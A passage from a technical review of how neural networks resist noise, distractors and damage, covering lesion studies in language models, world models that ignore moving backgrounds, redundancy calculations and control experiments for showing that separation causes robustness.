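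Networks trained without a distractor remembered the direction to within 10 degrees on average, but they failed when a distractor appeared. Accurate memory without a distractor therefore doesn't show that a network can resist distraction. These networks also made more errors when the distractor was far from the remembered direction (135 or 180 degrees) than when it was near (45 degrees). Two monkeys in an earlier experiment showed the opposite pattern.

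To find out what could protect the memory, Zahorodnii and colleagues designed networks by hand around a *ring attractor*. Its units are arranged by preferred direction, and a bump of activity stays where the first input put it. They found four solutions that each worked alone:

- *Gating* sends the input through a separate group of units, which the ring inhibits once it holds a memory.
- *A strong attractor* makes the connections within the ring much stronger than those from the input.
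- *Reshuffled tuning* gives each unit one preferred direction for inputs and a different, randomly offset one for memory.
- *Inverted tuning* does the same with an offset of exactly 180 degrees, but only for 45% of the units.

With inverted tuning, a distractor pushes 55% of the units towards its own direction and 45% towards the opposite one, leaving a net push of about 10%. The first input is still stored because the ring is empty when it arrives, so even a weak net push can determine where the bump forms. As with the cancelling readout, opposing contributions provide the protection, but here they cancel inside the memory.

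Ordinary training mostly produced networks with reshuffled tuning, but recordings from macaques suggested that the brain uses a different solution. In the medial superior temporal area, which processes visual motion, some neurons kept their preferred direction during the delay while others reversed it. Across two datasets, the recorded activity was closest to that of a hand-designed network with both gating and inverted tuning.

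The pattern of errors also favoured combining inverted tuning with gating. With inverted tuning alone, far distractors caused more errors than near ones because they made the inverting units more active. With gating added, near distractors caused more errors, as in the monkeys. The gate units that had just passed on the first direction were still active, so a similar direction could pass through before the gate closed. The behavioural evidence is only suggestive, because the monkeys were remembering locations and the neural recordings came from other experiments on motion. Still, tests should report errors for near and far distractors separately, because networks with the same average error can fail on different ones.

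### Agents with moving backgrounds

Many agents plan with a *world model*, a network that predicts how its internal state will change after each action. World models often learn by reconstructing the camera image from that state. Because every pixel adds to the training error, a moving background that fills most of the image can take up capacity needed for representing the agent's own limbs.

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *StarWM*, separate the two by choosing regions of the image before they reach the world model. Their method works as follows:

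1. An encoder turns each image into an 8 × 8 grid of feature vectors.
2. Four learned queries assign attention weights to the grid's cells. Each query can follow a different object or body part.
3. Two training signals set these weights. One rewards features from which a small network can infer the action taken between two frames. The other rewards features that are similar in consecutive frames and different in unrelated ones.
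4. The attended features enter the world model. A separate background network receives the full encoded image, compressed through a noisy bottleneck.
5. A decoder combines both streams to rebuild the image, using the attention weights to decide which stream fills each region. The reconstruction error trains the content of the streams, but a gradient block keeps it from changing the attention weights.
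6. When the agent plans ahead, it uses only the world model and discards the background stream.

The team used six simulated control tasks, such as walking and balancing a pole, with videos playing in the background. The video frames played either in order or shuffled. The table gives the average return over the six tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Agent | Treatment of irrelevant content | Frames in order | Frames shuffled |
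|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | None, rebuilds the whole image | 165 | 247 |
| DenoisedMDP | Splits the internal state by control and reward | 96 | 109 |
| Iso-Dream++ | Splits the internal state by control | 55 | 105 |
| R2-Dreamer | Learns without rebuilding images | 574 | 140 |
| StarWM | Selects image regions | 437 | 472 |
| StarWM with reward | Selects regions, also using reward | 538 | 542 |

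On plain backgrounds, DreamerV3 averaged 826 and StarWM 794, so clean performance does not explain StarWM's advantage. But a separate compartment for irrelevant content is not enough, since DenoisedMDP and Iso-Dream++ both have one and did worse than DreamerV3, which does not. R2-Dreamer, which also lacks one, did best when the frames were in order.

What determines where information goes seems to matter more. When Zhang and colleagues let the reconstruction error change StarWM's attention weights, performance collapsed with shuffled frames. It also collapsed when they removed the two signals in step 3 and let the world model's own errors train the attention. *TaskSense* (2026) likewise uses action prediction to select regions before encoding, and reconstructs only those regions.

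The agents were trained and tested with the same pool of background clips, so these scores do not measure how well they would perform with unfamiliar videos.

### When useful information is discarded

StarWM's first training signal identifies what the agent controls, which does not always include everything relevant to the task. In one of the six tasks, the agent moves a cup to catch a ball on a string. Its actions affect the ball only indirectly, and the ball moves too much for the second signal to detect it reliably. On this task, StarWM's return fell from 948 on a plain background to 98 with shuffled frames and 114 with frames in order.

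DreamerV3 also did badly, so a low score alone does not prove that the ball was lost. But when the team also let reward predictions guide the attention, the return rose to about 303 with both backgrounds. This change therefore recovered some of the missing information, though the agent still scored only a third of what it did without distractions.

A stationary target can also disappear from a model's representation. In a reaching task, StarWM scored 690 when the video frames were shuffled but only 391 when they were in order. Like the target, an ordered video changes little from one frame to the next, so it can draw attention away from the target. Adding reward raised the score with ordered frames to 789. The equivalent failure in a gripper would be to ignore an object rolling towards it because the gripper did not cause the movement.

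CF-JEPA loses information in a different way, by dividing its internal state into 128 dimensions for what the agent controls and 64 for everything else, and planning with only the first part. Training makes actions easy to infer from the first part and hard to infer from the second. With two moving rectangles at the edge of the image, CF-JEPA succeeded in 48% of trials on a reaching task, compared with 10% for a model that also learns to infer actions but does not divide its state. On a block-pushing task, the two models were almost equal with two rectangles (87% and 86%), but with 64 rectangles CF-JEPA succeeded in 57% of trials and the undivided model in 27%. The models also differ in how training keeps the internal state from collapsing to a constant, so the division may not account for the whole gain.

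On the pushing task, CF-JEPA did better after training with distractors (87%) than after training without them (78%), even when tested on clean images. Byrd and colleagues suggest that training forces both parts of the state to carry information, so without a distractor to fill the second part, some information about the block ends up there, where the planner can't use it. In support of this, linear probes recovered the block's position and angle better from the first part after training with distractors. A strict division can therefore do the most harm in a clean environment.

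Shen and colleagues' model, ConfigWM, receives a short description of the target, so it does not have to infer what matters from control. Its encoder learns to use this description and a cluttered image to predict what the clean image would look like. With eight distractors, ConfigWM kept 83.8% of its success rate on clean images, while the other models kept 42.0% on average, even though they had trained with the same number of distractors. ConfigWM also had an advantage in training, because its encoder learned from matched pairs of cluttered and clean images.

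The description must also name the right object. When the researchers named a different object in the scene, average success fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% of an agent acting at random. This confirms that the description controls what the model keeps, so one wrong word can make the model discard the target.

What counts as a distractor can change after training. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) warns that methods tied to the training task often degrade, and can fail entirely, when a new distractor appears or something previously irrelevant becomes important for safety. For example, a hand near a robot's gripper may be irrelevant during training but become an obstacle when the robot is in use. A builder can test for this by swapping the roles of target and distractor, then checking whether a refitted readout can still recover the object the network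 had learned to ignore.

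## Testing against damage

Damage changes the network itself, whereas noise and distractors change the signals it processes. A lesion test should measure both how much the lesion harms overall performance and whether the harm is limited to one function.

Suppose the gripper's network both sets the grip width and plans the arm's path. In one design, losing ten units lowers success by 30 percentage points on width and 2 on path. In another, it lowers success by 5 points on each. The first design confines the harm mostly to one function, but the second is more robust. The double dissociation index of Saha and colleagues measures how well harm is confined, so a network can score well because each of its functions is easy to destroy.

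### Ten units lost out of a hundred

Suppose a layer of 100 units carries five signals, one for each of five functions. Ten units, chosen at random, fail and output zero. If each signal sits on a single unit, the chance of losing at least one signal is

1 − (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86)/(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 41.6%

If each unit instead fails independently with a probability of 10%, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

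Each signal can instead be spread over all 100 units with weights of +0.1 and −0.1, in patterns at right angles to one another. Each signal's frozen readout uses the same weights as its pattern. After the loss of 10 units, the readout collects 90% of the signal and 90% of the noise variance. Its signal-to-noise ratio (the signal's standard deviation divided by the noise's) falls to 0.9/√0.9 ≈ 0.95 of its original value, so every function gets about 5% worse but none disappears.

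The loss also makes the signals leak into one another. In the intact layer, multiplying the weights of two patterns unit by unit gives 50 products of +0.01 and 50 of −0.01, which cancel. Removing ten at random leaves a remainder with a standard deviation of

0.01 × √(10 × 90/99) = 0.03

Typically, about 3% of one signal leaks into another's readout. If the signals vary equally and the original ratio was 2, the loss lowers it to 1.90, and leakage from the other four signals lowers it further to 1.88. If the original ratio was 10, the loss lowers it to 9.5, and leakage lowers it further to 8.0. A refitted readout could cancel the leakage, because the five damaged patterns are still linearly independent.

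The spread code is both separate and redundant. Deleting one signal's direction from the intact layer removes that signal completely and leaves the other four untouched. Deleting ten units hardly harms any of the five signals. A designer can also combine separation with redundancy by giving each function its own group of 20 units that all carry that function's signal.

| Arrangement | Ten random units fail | The ten most harmful units fail |
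|---|---|---|
| One unit per function | 42% chance of losing at least one function | All five functions disappear |
| Twenty units per function | Ratios fall by about 5% on average, with no leakage | One function's ratio falls by 29% |
| All 100 units for every function | Ratios fall by about 5%, with about 3% leakage | Ratios fall by about 5%, with up to 10% leakage between two functions |

Redundancy needs unused capacity, either extra units or empty directions, so spreading signals across units isn't enough by itself to protect them. Without noise, and with each signal's variance set to 1, the average squared error after ten random losses is 0.1 for the one-unit code and 0.014 for both of the others. But if the spread code carried 100 signals instead of five, leakage would raise its error to 0.1 as well. The earlier code with two factors on two units also had no spare dimensions, which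 is why rotating it didn't lower the average error.

Groups of 20 are a good choice when failures are scattered, because they prevent leakage. But if neighbouring units tend to fail together, for example because they share a chip, such a failure could remove half of a group, so full spreading is safer.

### What replaces the lost activity

An experimenter who disables a unit has to choose what the rest of the network receives in place of its output. Suppose a gripper unit's activation varies with object size, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the readout subtracts 5 to get the size.

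- *Zeroing* sets the activation to 0. The readout is then wrong by 5 on average, and its mean squared error is 26.
- *Mean replacement* sets the activation to 5. The size information disappears but the readout isn't pushed off centre, so the error is 1.
- *Swapping* inserts the activation from another input. A randomly chosen object gives an error of 2, and an object that differs from the average by the same amount in the opposite direction gives an error of 4.
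- *Re-initialising* replaces the unit's weights with random ones. The unit stays active, but its activity no longer has its learned meaning, so the error depends on the random draw.
- *Added noise* disturbs the activation or the weights by a chosen amount. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in this activation gives an error of 0.25.

Zeroing a unit's output is a realistic test for a unit that fails by going silent, but it exaggerates how much information the unit carried if zero is an unusual value for it. For units that are often silent, zeroing can do less damage than replacing the output with its mean. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that zeroing harmed image networks less than mean replacement did.

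The effects of damage may also appear only when a task is difficult. In *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024) lesioned the network controlling a simulated four-legged robot by holding selected neurons at their average activity over a walking cycle. They then pushed the robot sideways for 80 milliseconds, typically with a force of 3.5 times its body weight, and measured the share of trials in which it recovered. This test can reveal effects that would not show during ordinary walking. Someone building a gripper can likewise test lesions while adding noise or placing a second object in view.

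### Lesions within and across domains

Large language models provide some of the clearest evidence that harm from damage can be contained. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning.

Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To find the neurons behind a task, the team estimated how much swapping each neuron's activation between the two questions would change the answer. They did this by multiplying the difference in the neuron's activation by the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer. They kept the top 0.1% of the neurons that favoured the right answer, about 1,300 to 2,500 per model.

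They then lesioned the neurons chosen for one task while the model performed another, replacing those neurons' activations with their values from the other question in the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

The effects of damage were most contained for language. Lesions of language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points on non-language tasks. Lesions of physical reasoning neurons lowered accuracy by 16.0 points on other physical reasoning tasks and by 4.1 points on the rest. For social reasoning, the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

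The team repeated the experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two other kinds of lesion. Each cell shows the accuracy loss in percentage points, first on tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the lesioned neurons | Swapped activations | Mean replacement | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
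| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Every kind of lesion did more harm within the domain than outside it, so the basic result doesn't depend on swapping. But swapping did much more damage than the other lesions, because it adds evidence for the wrong answer rather than just removing evidence for the right one. The other two columns are more relevant to what happens when neurons fail, and no lesion in them caused a drop of more than 8.5 points.

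Swapping can also miss some of the harm to other domains. It changes a neuron's activation only if the neuron responds differently to the two questions in a pair, so a neuron that helps the model parse both questions equally well would keep nearly the same activation. This may be why language neurons look most specialised under swapping. Lesioning them affected other domains 2% as much as language with swapping, but 8% to 10% as much with zeroing or mean replacement.

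Larger lesions were less contained. When Han and colleagues swapped the top 5% of neurons in the same model instead of the top 0.1%, the loss rose from 18.3 to 43.0 points within a domain and from 2.0 to 16.6 points across domains. Containment scores should therefore be reported with the size of the lesion.

The averages also combine closely and distantly related tasks. The formal domain includes the same sums written in digits and in words, so some of the harm within it may reflect shared arithmetic rather than a common system for formal reasoning. Because the team selected the most influential neurons, the results do not show how well the models would withstand random failures.

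### Imitating aphasia

Aphasia, a loss of language ability caused by brain damage, has long been a standard example of how damage can impair some abilities while largely sparing others. In the classic descriptions, Broca's aphasia makes speech effortful and ungrammatical but largely spares comprehension, while in Wernicke's aphasia speech stays fluent but loses much of its meaning. Several teams have tried to reproduce these patterns in language models.

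Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, compared OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, with OLMo, a dense model without separate experts. They trained copies of each model on transcripts from people with one of two types of aphasia and recorded which components contributed most to that training. They then re-initialised the corresponding components in the original models, up to 2% of the total. In OLMoE, which has 64 experts in each of 16 layers, 2% is about 20 experts.

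The team scored the damaged models with a text version of a clinical test on which people without aphasia score above 93.8 out of 100. Scores fell as the lesions grew, and targeted lesions did more harm than random ones of the same size. The Broca and Wernicke lesions eventually reduced the dense model to similarly low scores, but in the expert-based model the Wernicke lesion lowered the score faster than the Broca lesion did.

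Wang and colleagues take the different curves as a sign that experts separate language functions better. The curves alone do not establish this, because each score combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. Two lesions can lower a combined score at different rates while harming the same abilities. A double dissociation would require one lesion to harm speech more than comprehension and the other to do the reverse. The sample answers differ by lesion, but they are only a few illustrations. Experts are also not equivalent to the dense model's components, since an expert is a small network and each of those components is a single hidden dimension.

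In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed 25% to 100% of the weights in one matrix at a time in five models with about one billion parameters each. An automated scorer then checked more than 112,000 outputs for 21 individual symptoms, such as missing function words. Replacing weights with their average gave similar results to zeroing them.

Damage to attention and damage to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, produced slightly different mixtures of symptoms. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of outputs after attention lesions and 59.4% after feed-forward lesions. The overall distance between the two symptom profiles was 3.7 percentage points. Zeroing a matrix completely raised it to 8.1 points.

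The models also failed differently from people with aphasia. Repetition loops appeared in 43% of the models' outputs but 11% of the human texts, while unclear meaning appeared in 14% of the models' outputs and 45% of the human texts. In a smaller set scored by speech-language experts, 50 of the 306 human texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did. Roll and colleagues accept that some lesions resemble some types of aphasia more than others, but conclude that the differences are much larger than the similarities.

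These results are compatible with the strong containment in Han and colleagues' experiments. A whole weight matrix contributes to many functions, whereas Han and colleagues selected a tiny set of neurons by their effect on one task. A network's functions need not be divided along the named parts of its architecture, so lesioning a whole layer can fail to reveal a separation within it.

The same symptom data show that the amount of harm can change with little change in its pattern. Models trained to follow instructions had 81% fewer symptoms after lesions than their base versions, but the relative frequencies of the symptoms were similar (average correlation 0.86). Larger models also seemed harder to damage. In a limited test with a seven-billion-parameter model, removing a component from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, but damaging several layers at once did.

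Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, damaged LLaVA 1.6, a model that processes both images and text. They multiplied each affected weight by 1 + ε, where ε was random noise with a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. This is severe damage, because even the weakest noise reverses the sign of about 18% of the affected weights. They damaged one layer at a time, varied the share of units affected from 10% to 100%, and asked the model to name pictures.

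The share of correct answers fell gradually from 96.5% under the mildest damage to 0.6% under the most severe. Averaged over all damage strengths, accuracy was 20% after damage to the first layer and 72% after damage to the last. As damage to late layers increased, the errors were first words with a related meaning and then invented words, while damage to early layers soon led to invented words or no answer at all.

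For 97.8% of 278 stroke survivors, some setting of the damaged model matched the person's response frequencies in at least six of seven categories. This figure depends heavily on the size of the search, which covered 4,000 settings with 50 random seeds each. With only five settings drawn at random, 34.9% of people had such a match, compared with 25.8% of artificial profiles that combined the category frequencies independently. The damaged model reproduces some of the structure in human errors, but much less than the 97.8% match rate suggests.

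In a control experiment more relevant to separation, Yang and colleagues restricted the noise to the units most active during naming and found nearly the same rate of matches with patients' errors. The matches therefore did not depend on damaging a specialised set of units.

### Predicting which losses hurt

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's class selectivity poorly predicted how much damage removing it would do to their image networks. Networks that had memorised random labels were more sensitive to losing units than networks that had learned real patterns.

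Selectivity is a poor guide partly because it describes one unit in isolation. If two units both report the object's size and nothing else, each is highly selective, but the gripper can afford to lose either one. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, measure what the other units cannot replace. For a target Y, such as size, the vulnerability of unit *i* is

vᵢ = I(Xᵢ; Y | all other units) / I(all units; Y)

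The numerator is the information that unit *i* adds once the activity of all the other units is known, and the denominator is the information in the whole layer. The sum of vᵢ over all units is the average number of units on which a piece of information critically depends.

A related measure, redundancy, adds up the information that each unit carries alone and divides the sum by the same total. If three units all copy the size, redundancy is 3 and vulnerability is 0. If the size can only be worked out from all three together, redundancy is 0 and vulnerability is 3. If any two of the three units are enough to work out the size but one alone carries no information about it, both measures are 0. This last code is fully distributed but survives the loss of any single unit.

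The team tested the vulnerability measure in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of five neurons each. They zeroed each neuron in turn and measured the loss of accuracy. Vulnerability predicted this loss well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 across the three layers and between 0.47 and 0.83 within each layer. Common shortcuts, such as the size of a neuron's weights, mostly failed to predict it.

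They also trained networks with *dropout*, silencing one random neuron in a chosen layer each time the network processed an input. Dropout cut that layer's vulnerability by a factor of roughly 100 and left normal accuracy almost unchanged. Removing a neuron then lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in networks trained without dropout. Changing the training directly provides stronger evidence than the correlation, although dropout also trains later layers to cope with missing inputs.

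Protection against small losses may not extend to larger ones. Morcos and colleagues found that dropout protected networks against the loss of units only up to about the fraction dropped during training. Vulnerability has a similar limit, because it measures the effect of losing one unit at a time. If two identical units carry all the information about size, each has a vulnerability of zero, but losing both removes that information.

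A vulnerability of zero means that an ideal readout could recover the information from the other units if one were lost. The system may still fail, because a frozen readout may depend on the missing unit. Gutknecht and colleagues point out that lesions can therefore do more harm than the information measure implies.

Vulnerability is probably a less useful measure for large layers. In a network that rebuilt images of faces, with up to 2,048 units in a layer, it was essentially zero everywhere. With so many units and a limited set of images, the activations of almost any 2,047 units may identify an image uniquely, even if the network could not use them to rebuild it. For small layers, a builder can compute vulnerability separately for size and position. If a unit is critical for only one of these, the harm from its failure would be limited to that one.

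### Groups of similar units

In *A multilevel account of hippocampal function in spatial and concept learning*, Mok and Love (2023) started from an existing theory in which a single cluster can represent a concept such as "bird". They built a model that replaces each cluster with many neuron-like units but still keeps concepts separate.

When the model receives an example, the units that respond most strongly adjust towards it. They then adjust towards their own average, so they come to respond to similar things. Mok and Love compare this to birds forming a flock. Each flock represents a different group of examples, and its units are nearly interchangeable.

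The model learned six standard classification problems with between 50 and 3.2 million units. The larger number is the paper's figure for the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. Learning curves were similar across that range. As the number of units grew, removing some of them had less effect. Stronger adjustment towards the group's average during learning made the model more tolerant of noise.

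The arrangement resembles the groups of 20 units in the earlier calculation. If each unit fails independently with a probability of 10%, a concept held by one unit is lost 10% of the time, and a concept held by five units only 0.001%. The model supports redundancy within separate groups, but it doesn't test whether separate groups survive damage better than equally redundant mixed codes.

### Recovery through further learning

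A network that keeps learning may recover from a lesion that would disable a frozen one. Mallik and Ching (2025), in *Episodically adapted network-based controllers*, spread a controller over a network of units and disconnected some units from the system being controlled. The tasks were to move a simulated object to a target on a plane and to balance a pendulum upright on a cart.

The lesions occurred before, during or after learning. With an early lesion, the network learned to perform the task well without the missing units, although its solution differed considerably from the full network's. With a later lesion, the network adjusted and completed the task with a slightly worse solution.

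When units were lesioned during learning, the object still reached its target after its controller lost up to 80% of its units, but not after it lost 90%. The pendulum controller recovered from losing 20% but not 30%. The object's controller had ten units, each pushing in a fixed direction, so an 80% loss left two units and a 90% loss left one. The object's limit is consistent with geometry, since two units can usually move an object anywhere on a plane, whereas one can only push it along a line.

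Mallik and Ching attribute the pendulum's fragility to their simplified equations, which hold only near the upright position. A lesion can let the pendulum swing outside that range before the network has adapted. Spare capacity alone therefore does not predict recovery. The system must also stay safe while it relearns, so a gripper that drops a glass during that time fails the test.

### Self-repair in language models

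Language models can compensate for some lesions without further training. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A few attention heads copy the correct name, "Mary", to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only about 5%, because other heads took over.

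In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers. Disabling one attention layer changed what later layers did, and this partly restored the output. The models had been trained without dropout, so the effect does not require training with missing units.

Part of the compensation is a side effect of normalisation, which rescales the activity to a standard size. Suppose the answer signal has a strength of 3, of which one head contributes 1, and unrelated activity at right angles to it has a strength of 4. The total length is 5, so normalisation turns the answer signal into 3/5 = 0.60. Without the head, the signal is 2 and the total length is √20, so the normalised signal is 2/√20 ≈ 0.45. The head had contributed 0.20 to the normalised signal, but removing it lowers the signal by only 0.15, because normalisation now divides what is left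 by a smaller length.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) estimated that this step can restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect. They also found small sets of neurons that counteract the loss. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. Developers therefore can't rely on self-repair for every input.

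Self-repair also complicates lesion tests. A small drop in performance can mean that the removed part did little, or that it did a lot and later parts compensated. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter can measure the part's direct contribution to the output before the lesion and compare it with the drop afterwards. If a head contributes 2 units to the score for the correct answer but removing it lowers the score by only 0.6, the rest of the network has made up the other 1.4.

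Compensation is useful when hardware fails, but it is a problem when deletion is meant to remove a skill, as after gradient masking. In either case, the experimenter should also disable the parts whose activity changed most after the first lesion. Testing every pair of units in a layer of 100 would take 4,950 lesions, while choosing units by their change in activity narrows the search to a few likely backups.

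## Checking that separation is the cause

If a gripper network with separate directions for size and position works better in noise than a mixed network, separation may be the reason. But two such networks usually differ in other ways too. The evolved networks that Hintze and colleagues compared, for example, differed in wiring and type of activation as well as in smearedness. To show that separation is the cause, a builder has to change it and hold everything else constant.

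### Rival explanations

| Rival explanation | Why it could help | Control experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in training | Every layer learns to suppress noise | Train the mixed network with the same noise |
| A bottleneck | It removes irrelevant detail | Give both networks equally narrow layers |
| Quantisation | The lookup removes small errors | Quantise both codes with the same spacing, or neither |
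| More parameters | Extra units average out noise | Add ordinary units to the mixed network until the sizes match |
| Larger activations | The same noise is weaker relative to the signal | Scale both layers to the same total variance |
| Smaller weights | The readout passes on less noise | Put the same weight penalty on both networks |
| Less information | Fewer features interfere with one another | Refit readouts for every factor to check that none is missing |

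Quantisation is hard to rule out as an alternative explanation for robustness because it may also cause separation. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues name it as one of two pressures that favour putting each factor in its own part of the code. A quantised network could therefore be more separated and more robust even if the separation did not contribute to the robustness.

Smaller weights can be a rival explanation for a network's robustness, or they can be how separation produces it. In the earlier leakage calculation, the cancelling readout needs a weight vector twice as long at 30 degrees as at 90, which is why it doubles the noise. Forcing both readouts to have weight vectors of equal length would hide this benefit of a wide angle. A builder should first compare the networks without matching the weights, to find the total effect of separation, and then with matched weights, to find how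 much of the effect remains.

The most informative experiments directly change the property being tested. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks to be more or less selective, and Gong removed the distractors' content from a model's activity. Switching off a component after training is also useful. When Phua did this with the self-model, the agents remained just as robust.

### Changing the angle in trained networks

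Cho and colleagues ran the strongest direct test of the angle between subspaces. In all 12 architectures they examined, training on photographs widened the angle between the subspace for the number of dots in an image and the subspace for the proportion of white dots. Training also reduced the overlap between conditions.

A harder comparison, in which a linear readout had to pick the image with the higher proportion of white dots, showed why this might matter. On conflict trials, that image had fewer white dots than the other. For example, two of three dots might be white in one image and five of ten in the other. The table gives results for AlexNet, an older image network, after different kinds of training.

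| Training | Angle | Overlap | Accuracy, conflict trials | Accuracy, other trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8° | 0.28 | 49.9% | 76.9% |
| Photographs with correct labels | 31.6° | 0.08 | 60.6% | 78.9% |
| Photographs with shuffled labels | 1.8° | 0.57 | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Images of random noise | 1.6° | 0.56 | 72.5% | 52.3% |

The first two rows suggest that separation helps a readout resolve the conflict. The networks trained on shuffled labels are a useful control. They were trained on the same photographs for as long but ended up less separated than untrained networks, so exposure to photographs is not enough to separate the two quantities. The last two rows show that accuracy on conflict trials is a poor measure by itself, because the networks trained on noise did best on these trials but were close to chance on the others.

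Pretraining changes much more than an angle, so Cho and colleagues also edited the activity of one trained network per architecture. They made two kinds of edit within the few dimensions that carry number and proportion:

- To change the angle, they applied a smooth deformation that turned the two subspaces towards or away from each other by up to 15 degrees. Penalties on distortion kept the overlap nearly constant.
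- To change the overlap, they moved each response towards or away from the average for its condition, multiplying the distance by a factor between 0.25 and 4. The averages stayed in place, so the angle did not change.

After each edit, they trained new linear decoders and measured their accuracy. They then froze the decoders, removed the variation along one quantity's subspace and measured how much the error for the other quantity rose. Widening the angle between the subspaces reduced this rise in error but hardly changed accuracy. Increasing their overlap lowered accuracy and made the error rise more.

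Both results for the angle make sense geometrically. As long as the overlap stays the same, a refitted linear decoder can compensate for a change of angle. If the gripper's readout points along the size direction, damage that deletes all activity along the position direction leaves a fraction sin²θ of the size signal, which is 25% at 30 degrees and 50% at 45. But a readout that already cancels position loses nothing at any angle. The experiment therefore supports the specific claim that a wide angle protects a frozen readout when damage removes activity along the other factor's direction.

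The editing experiment does not show that the wider angle caused the better conflict accuracy, because the team did not repeat the conflict comparison on the edited activity. Differences between architectures suggest that overlap mattered more than the angle. In ViT-B/16, a transformer, pretraining widened the angle by only 3 degrees, but overlap fell from 0.19 to 0.07 and conflict accuracy rose from 62% to 95%. In PoolFormer-S24, the angle widened by 38 degrees, but conflict accuracy rose only from 61% to 74%. These figures come from single networks, so they are only suggestive.

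The edited activity went only to linear decoders, so the test does not show how the rest of each network would have responded. Each architecture had only one trained network, so the averages describe those 12 networks and cannot be used to estimate how much the effect varies between training runs. The overlap edit also uses the true number and proportion for each test image, so it could not be used in a working system.

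Widening an angle through training may not have the same effect as widening it by editing. Pretraining AlexNet reduced the damage to number decoding from 3.22 to 1.97 steps, as expected. But the damage to proportion decoding rose from 0.26 to 0.34 steps, even though the angle had widened by 26 degrees.

### The same function with different representations

A network's behaviour may reveal little about how it represents information. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved this for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. In the smallest such network, which has one hidden unit, the input weight w₁ turns the size *s* into the activation w₁s, and the output weight w₂ turns that into w₂w₁s. Any pair of weights whose product is 1 gives the correct size, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

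Noise in the input cannot distinguish these two networks, because both multiply it by 1. Now suppose that each weight receives independent noise with standard deviation τ. The mean squared error is

s² [τ² (w₁² + w₂²) + τ⁴]

For an object of size 1 and τ = 0.05, the typical error is 0.07 with weights (1, 1) and 0.5 with weights (10, 0.1). The balanced pair is therefore more robust to weight noise, although both pairs are equally robust to input noise.

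Braun and colleagues showed that the same holds in larger networks. Robustness to input noise constrains the network's overall input-output function, because the network should ignore input directions that never varied in training, but it leaves the hidden representation almost completely free. Good performance on new data did not fix the representation either. Robustness to weight noise does fix it, up to rotations and reflections.

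Noise in the hidden activations, which the theorems do not cover, reverses the ranking in the small example. The output weight multiplies this noise, so the pair (10, 0.1) passes on a tenth as much of it as (1, 1). This advantage comes only from a larger activation, so a fair test of separation has to match the scale of activity across the networks it compares.

In a network with two hidden units that outputs size and position, the error from weight noise grows with the sum of all the squared weights. That sum is 4 when each factor has its own unit, and it is still 4 when the code is rotated by 45 degrees. If the directions for size and position have length 1 but are only 30 degrees apart, the sum is 10. In this task, making the directions perpendicular reduces the error from weight noise, but giving each factor its own unit doesn't reduce it further.

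Even the preference for perpendicular directions depends on the task. Braun and colleagues call a representation *task-specific* if the training data fully determine how similar the activity patterns for different inputs are. Suppose a network has to output two values, size and size plus position, where size and position are independent and have equal variance. The code most robust to weight noise puts the directions for size and position 66 degrees apart, with a sum of squared weights of 4.5. Any code with perpendicular directions needs at least 4.8. The most robust code is task-specific but not disentangled, because it does not give each factor a part that stays the same when the other changes.

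Nonlinear networks can also have different hidden activity and still make the same predictions. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the team changed the hidden activity for 1,024 images until the patterns together formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same.

They also rewrote such networks in ways that preserve the output exactly. A ReLU unit passes on positive values and outputs zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the network's output. Duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies also preserves the output. Neither rewrite affected robustness to input noise, but both reduced robustness to weight noise. Duplication did less harm because the copies averaged out some of the noise.

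One easy control is to rewrite a network so that its separation score changes but its output does not. Because the output is the same, the score cannot explain how well the network handles noisy images. For example, duplicating units lowers the mutual information gap, a separation score, without changing any of the network's decisions.

### When noise causes both

The common-cause view is that noise during training produces both separation and robustness, so they occur together even if neither causes the other. Vafidis and colleagues' theorem on multitask learning already gave noise such a role, since without noise the tasks did not require the network to represent the factors.

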